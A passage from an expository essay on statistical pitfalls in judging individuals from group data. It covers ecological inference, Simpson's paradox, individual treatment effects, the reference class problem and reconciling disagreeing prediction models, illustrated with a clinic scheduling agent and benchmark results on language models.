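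The critics were right on the central point, since Kuriwaki and McCartan show that King's basic model needs the same constancy assumption as Goodman's regression. Respecting the bounds often makes estimates more precise, but it doesn't remove the bias when a group behaves differently in places where it is concentrated. An extended version of King's model can adjust for measured differences among areas, but this helps only if the analyst has measured the relevant ones.

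Kuriwaki and McCartan also measured the size of the errors. North Carolina publishes each voter's race and party registration, so they could add up 5.1 million voters by precinct, apply four methods to the totals, and compare the results with the actual figures. The records showed that 73.8% of Black voters and 19.5% of white voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 54 points. King's method estimated a gap of 72 points. All four methods overestimated it, including one that adjusted for income, education, age, population density and distance from a city. Black voters in mostly Black precincts were more Democratic than Black voters elsewhere, and those precincts had the most influence on the estimates.

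A second test used anonymous ballot records from 63 congressional districts to count people who voted for one party for president and another for the House of Representatives. In part of one Wisconsin district, 16% of Joe Biden's voters chose the Republican candidate for the House. Goodman's regression estimated 9%, and implied that 102% of Donald Trump's voters chose that candidate. Across the districts, the methods tended to underestimate such split votes. In both tests, the estimates made people look more typical of their group than they were. Errors in that direction are dangerous when an agent judges individuals by their group.

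### Simpson's paradox

Adding people together can mislead even when the agent has a record for each person. In Simpson's paradox, a comparison comes out one way in every subgroup and the opposite way in the combined data. Suppose a clinic telephones some patients to remind them of their appointments:

| | Reminder call | No call |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who had missed an appointment before | 120 of 300 missed (40%) | 50 of 100 missed (50%) |
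| Patients who had not | 8 of 100 missed (8%) | 42 of 300 missed (14%) |
| All patients | 128 of 400 missed (32%) | 92 of 400 missed (23%) |

Patients who got a call missed appointments more often in the combined figures but less often in each subgroup. This is because the staff mostly called patients with poor records, who were more likely to miss the appointment anyway. Half of the 800 patients had missed an appointment before, so if the subgroups differ in no other relevant way, calling everyone would give a missed-appointment rate of (40% + 8%) / 2, or 24%, and calling nobody would give (50% + 14%) / 2, or 32%. The calls help, and the subgroup figures are the right ones to use.

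But the same numbers can support the opposite conclusion. Suppose the clinic chose whom to call at random, and the callers offered early-morning slots, which many patients accepted. The first row now contains patients with early slots, and the second row contains patients with later ones. Within each row, patients who got a call still missed appointments less often. But the calls moved many people into early slots, which patients miss far more often, and this shift is part of the effect of calling. Because the clinic chose patients at random, the two columns are comparable, and the combined figures correctly show that calling raised the rate of missed appointments from 23% to 32%.

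The counts are identical in the two cases, so no calculation on them can show which figures to use. That depends on whether the difference between the rows influenced who got a call or resulted from the calls. The agent needs to know this to decide whether to call a patient, but not to predict attendance under the clinic's current practice. If all it knows about a patient is that the staff called, 32% is the right estimate in both cases.

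### When inference from groups is sound

The simplest solution is to find data that count the two traits together. The clinic's figure of 30% for patients under 30 comes from individual records, so it requires no ecological inference, though it still may not fit Dana. If the agent has only totals, the Duncan and Davis limits are always safe to use, and they are enough to decide when the whole range falls on one side of the decision threshold. An area whose residents all belong to one group gives that group's local rate directly.

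A single estimate requires the constancy assumption, at least among similar areas. Kuriwaki and McCartan show that an analyst can adjust for features of the areas, such as income or distance from a city, if the group's rate is unrelated to its share among areas that are alike in those features. The adjustment can also remove the variation the estimate depends on. For the Wallace vote, a natural feature to adjust for is the share of a county's people who were enslaved in 1860, but counties that were alike in that share later had such similar Black shares that there is little difference left to compare.

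An analyst can't prove the assumption from totals, but can ask how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to overturn a result. For party registration in North Carolina, Kuriwaki and McCartan found it hard to imagine a factor strong enough to erase the racial gap, even though their estimate of its size was about 10 points too high. An analyst may therefore be able to trust the direction of a group difference but not its estimated size. An analyst can also relax the assumption and report a range. *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* does this by letting a group's rate change in a straight line with the group's share, and tests the resulting bounds on 8,430 datasets with known answers. A small sample of individual records can help too, and King notes that even a modest survey can greatly improve the estimates.

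Even a correct group rate may not fit the people in question. After the 2004 election for governor of Washington State, challengers identified illegal voters and argued that those people had voted like the rest of their precincts. An expert witness compared this to estimating the baseball player Ichiro Suzuki's batting average from that of his whole team. The judge rejected the argument as an ecological fallacy.

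### Whether language models notice

Existing tests ask models to analyze data or judge a conclusion. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models simulated datasets containing traps such as Simpson's paradox and asked whether a treatment affected an outcome. The easiest version of the question named the confounder, a factor that influences both the treatment and the outcome, and asked whether Simpson's paradox was present. Harder versions removed these hints one by one. The models either answered directly from the data or wrote code to analyze it first. Another model graded the answers, and its scores differed from human graders' scores by an average of 11% of the maximum score.

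The published scores combine Simpson's paradox with Berkson's paradox, a false association that arises when data cover only a selected group, such as hospital patients. The models scored 14% to 41% when they answered directly and 5% to 62% when they used code. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest both ways. Across all fifteen kinds of problem in the benchmark, its direct score fell from 61% on the easiest wording to 18% on the hardest. With code, its score fell only from 57% to 33%, so being able to calculate made up for some of the hints missing from the hardest wording.

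Some models relied on names instead of data. When Du and colleagues changed only the name of a drink in one test, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated "HealthPlus" beneficial and "UltraSugar" harmful, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the drink beneficial every time, including when it was harmful. Models can also report a paradox where there is none. When asked whether Dutch research funding favored men, every model tested gave a wrong answer, citing either gender bias or Simpson's paradox, although a careful analysis supported neither.

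Much stronger models have replaced all of these, so the scores are a poor guide to agents in late 2026. But the skill with probabilities that Potash found in recent models doesn't guarantee that they will notice a missing variable. A newer test, *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), includes a question about a university department that admits a lower share of applicants than another overall, but a higher share of both science and humanities applicants. The model must judge whether the department is less fair, and the correct answer is that the overall rate doesn't justify that conclusion. The question includes the reversal, whereas an agent reading a district report would have to suspect one.

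No published experiment appears to test whether agents avoid these errors when they act. Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, predict that models will wrongly apply aggregated data to individuals, but they call the prediction exploratory and say it still needs extensive testing. The drop in scores without hints is a reason for concern, since someone who asks an agent to fill tomorrow's appointment book doesn't mention confounders. An agent may have an advantage over a model in a test because it can sometimes open the individual records and avoid the problem, but nobody seems to have measured how often agents do this.

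## Average treatment effects and the single patient

An agent with complete individual records avoids the problems of ecological inference, but the records can't show what a treatment does for one person. A patient who takes a drug and recovers might have recovered anyway, and nobody can observe the same patient over the same weeks without the drug. Statisticians call the result with treatment and the result without it the patient's potential outcomes. The treatment's effect on the patient is the difference between these two outcomes, only one of which happens.

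A randomized trial can estimate a treatment's effect on a group. Because patients are assigned to treatment at random, the outcomes of the untreated group are roughly what the treated group's would have been without treatment. The average treatment effect is the difference in mean outcome between the two groups. If 60% of patients recover with treatment and 40% recover without it, the effect is 20 percentage points.

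### How many patients a treatment helps

An average effect of 20 points does not mean that the treatment helped 20% of patients. It may have helped more and harmed others:

| | Would recover untreated | Would not recover untreated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would recover if treated | No difference | Helped | 60% |
| Would not recover if treated | Harmed | No difference | 40% |
| Total | 40% | 60% | 100% |

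In the trial, 60% of patients recover with treatment and 40% recover without it. These totals don't determine how many patients the treatment helps, meaning they recover only if treated, or harms, meaning they recover only if untreated. The share helped minus the share harmed must equal 20%. If the treatment harms nobody, it helps 20% of patients and makes no difference to the other 80%. At most, it helps all of the 60% who recover with treatment and harms the remaining 40%, so it affects every patient's recovery. The share helped is therefore between 20% and 60%, and the share harmed is between 0 and 40%. A larger trial would not narrow these ranges, because both extremes produce the same recovery rates.

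Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, give the general limits. If a share *p* recovers with treatment and a share *q* without it, then:

max(0, *p* − *q*) ≤ share helped ≤ min(*p*, 1 − *q*)

The share harmed is the share helped minus (*p* − *q*). Like Duncan and Davis's limits, the limits on these shares are calculated from the totals of a table. The upper and lower limits are equal only when the result under one of the options is certain. For example, if nobody recovers without treatment, the treatment can't prevent a recovery, and everybody who recovers with treatment was helped by it.

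Knowing more about the patients can narrow the limits on how many of them the treatment harms. Suppose the trial contains two equally large groups. In the first, 80% recover with treatment and 20% without. In the second, 40% recover with treatment and 60% without. The overall rates are still 60% and 40%, but the treatment must harm at least 20% of the second group, or 10% of all patients, though the trial can't show which ones.

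Researchers can sometimes give the same person both treatments in turn, but this works only if the effect is stable over time. Dawid and Senn describe a study that compared how much of a drug the body absorbed from two formulations. Each volunteer took both formulations more than once, and the researchers found no evidence that the difference between them varied from person to person. The average over all volunteers was a better guide to each volunteer than that person's own measurements, which varied too much at random.

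### One relative effect, many absolute benefits

Reports of trials often give a relative effect, such as "the drug halves the risk of a stroke". How much a patient gains from this depends on the patient's baseline risk, which is the risk without treatment. Suppose the drug also causes a side effect as serious as a stroke in 2% of the people who take it:

| Baseline risk | Risk with the drug | Strokes prevented per 100 patients | Net benefit per 100 patients |
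|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 20 | 18 |
| 10% | 5% | 5 | 3 |
| 2% | 1% | 1 | −1 |

If 10% of the trial's patients have a baseline risk of 40% and the other 90% have a risk of 2%, the average risk is 5.8%. The drug prevents 2.9 strokes per 100 patients and causes 2 side effects, so on average it does more good than harm. Yet the 90% at low risk would be better off without it. Although the average is correct, an agent that used it to prescribe the drug to all similar patients would make the wrong choice for most of them.

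Surgery for localized prostate cancer is a real example of this pattern. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) reports an analysis of two trials in which removing the prostate cut the rate of death from the cancer by about 45%, with no sign that this percentage varied with the patient's risk. For the quarter of current patients at lowest risk, a 45% cut would reduce the chance of dying of the cancer within fifteen years by only about 0.2 percentage points.

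An effect can also be constant on one scale and vary on another. In the earlier example, reminder calls reduced missed appointments by 10 percentage points among patients who had missed one before and by 6 points among the others. But the relative reduction was smaller in the first group, at 20% compared with 43%.

Medical studies often report odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A patient with a 90% risk has odds of 9 to 1. Halving the risk brings it down to 45%, but halving the odds brings the risk down only to about 82%. An agent that mistook halved odds for halved risk would overstate this patient's benefit more than fivefold. In *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials*, Philipona, Mainetti and colleagues (2026) imagined a treatment that halves every patient's risk, then fitted a standard statistical model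 that assumes the treatment changes every patient's odds by the same factor. The model predicted very little benefit for the patients at highest risk, even though they benefited most.

### Finding out who benefits

Trial reports usually look for differences among patients by comparing one pair of subgroups at a time, such as men with women or old with young. These comparisons often give wrong answers. If a drug works equally well for everybody and researchers test twenty unrelated subgroup differences at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look real. Trials also miss real differences. When researchers split a trial into two equal halves, the difference between the two effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect, so they would need four times as many patients to detect a difference as large as the overall effect. And a patient who is old, female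 and diabetic belongs to three subgroups, whose results may conflict.

Kent, Paulus and colleagues (2020), in *The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement*, recommend using all of a patient's relevant characteristics at once. They distinguish two ways of doing so:

- In risk modeling, researchers first build a model that predicts each patient's risk of the outcome. They then sort the trial's patients by predicted risk, often into quarters, and compare treated with untreated patients in each quarter.
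- In effect modeling, researchers build a single model that includes the treatment and lets its effect vary with individual characteristics, such as age or a blood test.

The risk model can come from outside the trial. If researchers build it from the trial's own data, they should use treated and untreated patients together. A model built only from the untreated patients will fit chance patterns in that group too closely, which can make the treatment's effect appear to vary when it does not.

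Kent and colleagues illustrate risk modeling with a trial that compared invasive with non-invasive care for patients with acute heart disease. The eighth of patients at highest risk had bad outcomes about eight times as often as the quarter at lowest risk. Invasive care did the high-risk patients more good than harm, but the low-risk patients did not benefit. Effect modeling is more flexible than risk modeling, but it tests many possible differences and so shares the weaknesses of subgroup analysis. The statement's panel recommended effect modeling only for differences that already had strong support.

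Selby and colleagues reviewed 65 reports that cited the statement and together modeled data from 162 trials. They judged whether each claimed difference among patients was credible, using criteria such as earlier evidence, the number of differences tested and whether the result held in other data. They found the claims credible for 20 of the 23 risk models that claimed a difference (87%), compared with 10 of the 31 effect models that did (32%). Nine of those 10 effect models had passed a test on separate patients.

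The gap partly reflects the criteria, which favor a method that tests one well-supported difference with cutoffs chosen in advance. Two of the reviewers were also closely involved in producing the statement, as they acknowledge. But the review found other signs that effect models are unreliable. Two teams applied the same type of machine-learning method to the same blood-pressure trials, and only one found that the effect varied among patients. In another analysis, the answer changed depending on the random number used to start the computation.

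In 24 of the 65 reports, the differences were both credible and large enough to change treatment. In 19 of these, the treatment worked on average, but the models predicted no benefit or even net harm for 5% to 67% of patients. In a trial of a drug to prevent blood clots in cancer patients, for instance, the two thirds at lowest risk did not benefit and had more bleeding. Conversely, low-dose aspirin made no overall difference to healthy people aged 70 or more, but the fifth at highest risk appeared to benefit. Such differences are probably less common than the review suggests, because analyses that found none may have gone unpublished.

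Patients at higher risk don't always benefit more from treatment. Sadatsafavi, Hoogland and colleagues (2026), in *Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects*, warn that doctors often assume they do, without evidence. In one trial that Selby and colleagues cover, vitamin A injections protected the lungs of extremely premature babies in the lower-risk half, but showed no sign of helping the quarter at highest risk. Some patients may be too ill for a treatment to make a difference. An agent that gives treatment or reminder calls to the people at highest risk should therefore check its assumption that they benefit most.

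Philipona and colleagues compared risk modeling and effect modeling on simulated trials, where they knew every patient's true expected benefit. With 500 participants, risk modeling was more accurate in most scenarios and never worse. With 2,000, it was still usually better. With 5,000, effect modeling was better in about half the scenarios and worse in about a quarter, though the differences were mostly small. Since most real trials have fewer than 500 participants, risk modeling is usually the safer choice. Its main weakness is that it misses characteristics that change the treatment's effect without affecting the baseline risk, though Philipona and colleagues think these are rare. They tested only one family of regression models, so other methods may compare differently.

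Even a perfect model may not separate the patients who benefit from those who don't. In *Evaluating the influence of treatment-effect heterogeneity on discrimination*, Bouvier, Peyrot and colleagues (2026) invented twenty populations and assumed that the model knew the exact average effect for every type of patient. They took pairs of patients who benefited by different amounts and calculated how often the model predicted more benefit for the one who benefited more. The model was right for 54% to 98% of pairs, depending on the population, compared with 50% for guessing. It did best where the treatment greatly helped many patients and greatly harmed many others, and poorly where all the effects were small, which is common in real trials. These percentages depend on an assumption about how each patient's outcome with the treatment relates to their outcome without it, which no trial can test.

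### Whether to count helped and harmed patients separately

The computer scientists Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl want treatment decisions to take account of how many patients a treatment helps and how many it harms. They narrow the limits on these shares by combining a trial with observational data, which come from patients who chose their own treatment. Dawid and Senn rework two of their examples. In both, a trial finds that 49% recover with treatment and 21% without. Among 100 men and 100 women outside the trial, the results are:

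| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Chose treatment | 70 | 70 |
| Recovered after choosing treatment | 49 | 19 |
| Declined treatment | 30 | 30 |
| Recovered after declining treatment | 21 | 21 |

We know from the trial that 49 of the 100 men would recover if all of them took the treatment, and 21 would recover if none did. Of the 70 who chose the treatment, 49 recovered, so none of the 30 who declined would have recovered with it. But 21 of those 30 recovered without it, so the treatment would have harmed them. These 21 are all the men who would recover if nobody took the treatment, so the 49 who took it and recovered would not have recovered without it. The treatment therefore helps 49% of men and harms 21%.

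The same steps give a very different answer for women. If all 100 took the treatment, 49 would recover, and only 19 of them would be women who chose it. So all 30 women who declined it would recover with it, compared with 21 without it. The treatment helps 28% of women and harms none, even though the trial's results were identical for both sexes.

Suppose a doctor counts each harmed patient three times as heavily as each helped one. The doctor would treat women but not men, because treatment harms 21% of men and helps 49%, and 3 × 21 is more than 49. Dawid and Senn object that 49% of men recover if the doctor treats them all and only 21% if the doctor treats none, so the extra weight on harm leads to 28 fewer recoveries per 100 men. They think the doctor should choose the option with the better expected outcome, given what is known about the patient. This rule requires only the recovery rates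 with and without treatment among similar patients, which a trial can estimate, and not the shares helped and harmed.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) similarly conclude in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* that, when the outcome is death, a policy that counts the two shares separately will generally lead to more deaths than one based on expected outcomes. They also dispute the claim that the Mueller and Pearl approach naturally fits medical ethics and the law.

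The disagreement matters when two treatments have the same average effect. Suppose one helps 20% of patients and harms nobody, while the other helps 60% and harms 40%. Someone who thinks causing harm is worse than failing to help will prefer the first. But if nothing distinguishes the patients beforehand, each has the same chance of recovery with either treatment, and so has no reason to prefer one. Dawid and Senn have the better argument. Their rule can still account for side effects, since a patient's expected outcome includes the chance and seriousness of each one.

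The calculation about men also shows that those who choose treatment differ in some important way from those who decline it. If the doctor asks each man what he would choose and follows the answer, 70 of 100 recover (49 + 21). Dawid and Senn agree that knowing what the patient would choose would improve the decision. So when the rate of harm may be high, an agent has reason to look for more information about the patient before it acts.

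The method also assumes that the people in the trial and those outside it are alike, including in how many would choose the treatment. Dawid and Senn doubt that this often holds. They cite an arthritis study whose two parts followed nearly identical plans. Patients in the two parts differed at the start, and results differed between the parts even among patients who took the same drug. The examples also gave unusually precise answers. With the same trial but other observational figures, the share of people harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 12%.

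Trial participants also differ from ordinary patients, which is a problem for both sides. But choosing by expected outcomes can still lead to the right treatment when the figures are somewhat inaccurate. If recovery is all that matters, the doctor only needs to know which option gives this patient the better chance. When the treatment has costs or side effects, the size of the difference matters as well.

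### Medical advice from chat systems and agents

In *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, Weisenthal (2025) contrasts treating a patient with answering a question well. A good treatment decision requires comparing the likely results of each option for this patient and weighing those results by how much the patient cares about them. Developers train a chat system to imitate text and then to give answers that users like. Neither goal involves finding out what happened to patients who followed the advice.

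Weisenthal's running example is statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. A system may emphasize their side effects if those dominated its training text, or favor diet and exercise if its raters did. Its recommendation may also depend on who asks, and Weisenthal cites a study in which clinicians and insurance agents received different recommendations. Different advice would be reasonable if the patient's goals changed, but who asks doesn't affect how well statins work.

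Following a guideline is safer, but it can still give the wrong answer for a particular patient. One guideline that Weisenthal discusses recommends statins when a patient's risk of heart disease or stroke exceeds a cutoff, such as 10%. Suppose statins reduce this risk by a quarter over ten years, so that a 12% risk falls to 9%. One patient with a 12% risk is happy to take a daily pill for that reduction. A second patient with the same risk had severe muscle pain on an earlier medicine and would risk more only for a reduction of at least 5 percentage points. A third has the same calculated risk but also has advanced cancer and is unlikely to live long enough to get most of the benefit. The guideline recommends a statin for all three, though it suits only the first.

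A system trained on doctors' notes would learn to recommend what doctors usually prescribe, whether or not it worked. To learn which treatment works best, developers need data on outcomes. A chess program can learn by playing millions of games, but developers can't ethically experiment on patients that way. Medical records contain outcomes, but doctors who follow the same guideline treat similar patients alike, which leaves few fair comparisons between treatments. The records may also omit the reasons for a doctor's choice.

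Weisenthal argues from the goals of training and reports no experiment, so we can't conclude from the argument how well current systems advise patients. Potash's tests showed that a system trained to imitate text can still learn to calculate. An agent could look up a statin's relative effect, calculate the patient's baseline risk with a validated tool, and work out the absolute benefit. Weisenthal suggests a more limited role, in which the system lists the benefits and risks, and the patient and doctor decide.

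The patient's medical file may show their baseline risk and other illnesses, but it rarely records how much they mind muscle pain, so the agent has to ask before it prescribes.

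## Choosing the group a person is compared with

To estimate a patient's baseline risk, an agent has to choose which other patients to compare them with. For Dana, the 30% rate among patients under 30 and the 45% rate among early bookers fall on opposite sides of the clinic's 40% threshold, so the choice of group determines whether the agent double-books. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

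The English logician John Venn described the problem of choosing a comparison group in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. He wrote that "every individual thing or event has an indefinite number of properties", so it belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Some of these classes contain others, as vertebrates include humans, while others only overlap. Venn's example was John Smith, who has tuberculosis and comes from a northern climate. Many people with tuberculosis come from elsewhere and most northerners don't have it, so neither class contains the other.

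### The narrowest class with enough data

In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. If the clinic knows that 24% of all patients and 30% of patients under 30 miss their appointments, it would follow this rule by using 30% for Dana, because that rate takes age into account. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, cites formal arguments that choosing the narrowest class makes predictions as accurate as possible.

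But a clinic has to estimate its rates from past patients, and narrow classes contain few of them. Ten yes-or-no facts divide people into 1,024 groups, so a clinic with 10,000 patients would have fewer than ten per group on average. Suppose patients who share all of Dana's recorded characteristics miss half their appointments, so the agent should double-book. If the clinic has records of 80 such patients, there is about a 5% chance that 40% or fewer of them missed their appointments, which would wrongly lead the agent not to double-book. With records of only 8, the chance is 36%. Reichenbach's condition that the statistics be reliable is meant to prevent this, but he didn't say how much data is enough.

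The preference for narrow classes leads, at its limit, to a class that contains only the person in question, and an American court once used such a class. Charles Shonubi was caught at New York's Kennedy Airport in 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin, and evidence showed at least seven earlier smuggling trips. His sentence depended on the total amount he had smuggled, so the court multiplied 427.7 grams by eight. After that judgment was set aside for lack of "specific evidence", analysts used data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport between Shonubi's first and last known trips. As Buchholz explains, critics then asked why the class should be Nigerian smugglers at that airport rather than all smugglers there or Nigerian smugglers at any airport. Shonubi was also a toll collector at the George Washington Bridge, so he could have been compared with other toll collectors there.

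To exclude classes like the last one, the philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed dividing people only by statistically relevant facts, meaning facts that change the probability of the outcome when learned. The result is the broadest class that no further fact would split into groups with different rates. The agent then doesn't need to narrow the class by irrelevant facts such as Dana's hair color. But Roth and Tolbert (2025) point out in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* that no finite set of records can show that every relevant fact has been found, because that would require checking every possible way of dividing the class.

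### Classes that overlap

Reichenbach's rule also gives no answer when neither class lies inside the other. The narrower class that Dana needs is patients under 30 who booked more than a month ahead, and the two known rates don't determine the rate in that class. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 patients with one appointment each. Both columns below are consistent with everything the agent knows:

| Patients | Missed, first possibility | Missed, second possibility |
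|---|---|---|
| Under 30, booked more than a month ahead | 16 of 80 (20%) | 44 of 80 (55%) |
| Under 30, booked later | 104 of 320 (33%) | 76 of 320 (24%) |
| 30 or over, booked more than a month ahead | 74 of 120 (62%) | 46 of 120 (38%) |
| 30 or over, booked later | 46 of 480 (10%) | 74 of 480 (15%) |

In each column, 30% of patients under 30 miss their appointments (120 of 400), as do 45% of those who booked more than a month ahead (90 of 200). But the rate for patients like Dana, who are in both groups, is 20% in one column and 55% in the other. Both figures fall outside the range of 30% to 45%, so averaging the two known rates could be badly wrong. For such cases, Reichenbach advised collecting data on the overlap between the groups.

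Counts sometimes contain more information than the separate rates do. Roth and Tolbert discuss a puzzle in which 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only 10 of them pay. Ten of those present are Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and three are Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the scouts and 33% based on the Canadians. The counts show that he paid, although Roth and Tolbert present the case as having no clear answer. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, which would make eleven people if the groups didn't overlap. Only ten people paid, so at least one of them must be both a scout and a Canadian, and only Alfred is both. If 20 people had paid, the counts would not determine whether Alfred did. An agent should therefore look at the counts, when it has them, before choosing between percentages.

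The philosopher Henry Kyburg worked out rules for settling conflicts between classes. Kyburg (1989), in *Beyond Specificity*, illustrates three of them with birds:

- Prefer the more specific class. Most birds fly, but Tweety is a penguin and penguins don't, so Tweety probably doesn't fly.
- Take account of how the individual was selected. A room has ten cages. Nine of them each hold one sparrow and two penguins, and the tenth holds 171 sparrows and two penguins. Of the 200 birds, 90% can fly. But if someone picks a cage at random and then a bird from it, the chance of getting a bird that can fly is only 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 171/173, or about 40%.
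- Prefer the larger sample when it contains the smaller one. If 75% of a sample of 10,000 birds can fly, but only 50% of 5,000 birds within that sample can, use the 75%.

The second rule matters to an agent that sees only some of a clinic's patients, such as those who telephone to change an appointment. The rate among all patients would be right for them only if every patient were equally likely to call. The third rule needs care. In Kyburg's example, 7,500 of 10,000 birds can fly, but only 2,500 of those are in the smaller sample of 5,000, so all of the other 5,000 birds can fly. Such a split would almost never happen by chance, so something must distinguish the two halves, and an agent that finds a similar gap should look for the cause before it pools the records.

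Kyburg tentatively concluded that these rules were enough. *Computing Reference Classes* (Loui, 2013), which dates from 1986, describes a first computer program for applying them. But none of the three rules decides between Dana's two classes. In such cases Kyburg's theory usually gives an interval that covers both rates, here 30% to 45%. This reflects the uncertainty better than picking one rate, but the clinic's 40% threshold is inside the interval, so the agent still can't use it to decide what to do. The table also shows that the true rate for patients like Dana may be outside the interval.

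### Whether another definition of probability helps

In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the problem applies to all the leading theories of probability. Philosophers used to treat it as an objection only to frequentism, which defines a probability as a rate in some class. But if a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, somebody must decide how to describe the set-up. If it is a share of equally possible cases, it depends on how one divides the cases. If it measures how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, somebody must decide what counts as evidence.

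A probability can instead be understood as a degree of belief, which needs no reference class. But if any consistent set of beliefs is acceptable, an agent could be 5% or 95% sure that Dana will miss the appointment, and the theory gives no reason to act on either figure. Hájek called such accounts "no-theory" theories. If beliefs must match known rates, the agent must still choose between 30% and 45%. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) agrees with Hájek that the real difficulty is deciding which objective facts should constrain a belief about an individual.

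Hájek separated two versions of the problem. The metaphysical version asks what Dana's true probability of missing the appointment is. The epistemological version asks which probability the agent should rely on. To answer the first, Hájek proposed a change to the foundations of probability theory. Textbooks usually start from unconditional probabilities and define conditional ones from them:

*P*(*A* given *B*) = *P*(*A* and *B*) / *P*(*B*)

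Hájek took conditional probability as basic. A probability is then always relative to some condition, much as a speed is relative to whatever is treated as stationary. The chance of a missed appointment is 30% given that the patient is under 30, and 45% given that the patient booked more than a month ahead. These two statements don't conflict, and on this view Dana has no probability of missing the appointment apart from such conditions. Hájek conceded that this leaves the epistemological problem unsolved. The clinic still has to choose which probability to use when deciding whether to fill the slot.

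Even the odds in a casino depend on how the situation is described. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, recalls that in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette results better than the wheel's seemingly fixed odds allow. Höltgen adds that stating the condition doesn't always determine the probability. Two life tables can give different death rates for the same kind of person, just as the clinic could calculate the rate for patients under 30 from last year's records or from the last ten years'.

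### Models that disagree about the same person

Most institutions that predict individual outcomes train a statistical model on hundreds of facts about each person. The model in effect groups similar people, so no one chooses a reference class by hand. Roth and Tolbert argue that this hides the reference class problem without removing it, because different models group people differently. Equally accurate models can therefore give different predictions for the same person, which computer scientists call predictive multiplicity.

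Suppose one company sells a model that predicts the rates in the first column of the earlier table, and another sells a model that predicts the rates in the second. Both models match the clinic's rates by age and by booking date. If the true rate in every row is halfway between the two predictions, the models are equally accurate, because each is wrong by the same amount about the same people. But the first model gives Dana a 20% chance of missing the appointment and the second gives her a 55% chance, so whether the agent double-books depends on which model the clinic bought.

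Buchholz is more optimistic about deep neural networks, which underlie today's language models. In classical statistics, a model that uses too many facts about too few people tends to memorize its data and predict new cases badly. Some neural networks fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well. Buchholz argues that they can therefore use very narrow classes without losing reliability, and so overcome the problem in some situations. Roth and Tolbert reply that equally accurate neural networks often make different predictions about the same person. Their reply is convincing when the decision is about one person, because good average accuracy is compatible with either prediction for Dana and so can't show which one to use.

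### Reconciling two models

The disagreement between two models can be used to improve them. Roth and Tolbert describe a procedure, which Roth, Tolbert and Scott Weinstein introduced in 2023, that works as follows:

1. Choose a tolerance ε, such as 10 percentage points. Find the people for whom the two predictions differ by more than ε. If they make up less than a share ε of the population, stop.
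2. Divide these people into those for whom the first model's prediction is higher and those for whom the second's is. Take a group that contains at least a share ε/2 of the population. At least one of the two must be that large.
3. Compare each model's average prediction for this group with the rate that the group's records show. The two averages differ by more than ε, so whatever the true rate is, at least one model must be off by more than ε/2.
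4. Correct that model by moving its predictions for the group up or down until their average matches the observed rate.
5. Return to the first step with the corrected models.

The clinic's two models differ by more than its 10-point tolerance for 200 of its 1,000 patients. For the 80 of these who are under 30 and booked more than a month ahead, including Dana, the first model predicts a 20% chance of a missed appointment and the second predicts 55%. The clinic's records show that 30 of the 80 missed their appointments (37.5%). Both models are 17.5 points off, so the clinic corrects both to 37.5%. It then does the same for the other 120, who are older and also booked more than a month ahead. The models predicted 62% and 38% for them, and the actual rate is 50%. The remaining differences are all under 10 points, so the clinic stops. The agent now leaves Dana's slot alone, whichever model it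 uses.

Here the clinic could have looked up patients under 30 who booked more than a month ahead. But nobody can check every combination of hundreds of recorded facts. The disagreement between the models identifies a group worth checking, even if that group has no name.

Each correction also improves a model's Brier score, a common measure of accuracy. The score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. In the example, each model's score falls from 0.171 to 0.167. In general, moving a group's predictions by a gap *g* lowers the score by *g*² times the group's share of the population. The procedure only corrects gaps of more than ε/2 in groups whose share is at least ε/2, so each correction lowers a score by at least (ε/2)² × (ε/2), or ε³/8. Since a Brier score can't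 fall below zero, the procedure must eventually stop.

When the procedure stops, both models are at least as accurate as they were at the start, and they differ by more than ε for at most a share ε of the population. This guarantee holds with a probability that the user chooses in advance, such as 95%. Roth and Tolbert give an example in which both models start with a score of 0.1 or less and the tolerance is 5 points. The procedure then takes on the order of 800 rounds and needs on the order of 34,000 records. These figures leave out constant multipliers, so they indicate only the rough scale. The amount of data needed does not depend on how many facts are recorded about each person.

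The procedure's main condition is that the records are a random sample of the people the models will make predictions about. A clinic that changed its booking system last month may not meet this condition. A lender may not either, because it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Someone also has to run the procedure, because models trained in the usual way can continue to make conflicting predictions.

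This is a real advance for a hospital with thousands of patients. When two models make very different predictions for many people, the hospital can find out that at least one is wrong instead of accepting both as equally justified. But the right prediction for one person may still be uncertain. At a tolerance of 5 points, the models may differ by more than that for 50 patients in 1,000, and Dana may be among them. Differences within the tolerance can also matter, because predictions of 38% and 42% fall on opposite sides of the clinic's threshold. Even if both models give Dana 37.5%, that may be an average over some patients who nearly always come and others who rarely do. Roth and Tolbert accept that their method doesn't solve the problem for individuals.

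### Whether there is a problem at all

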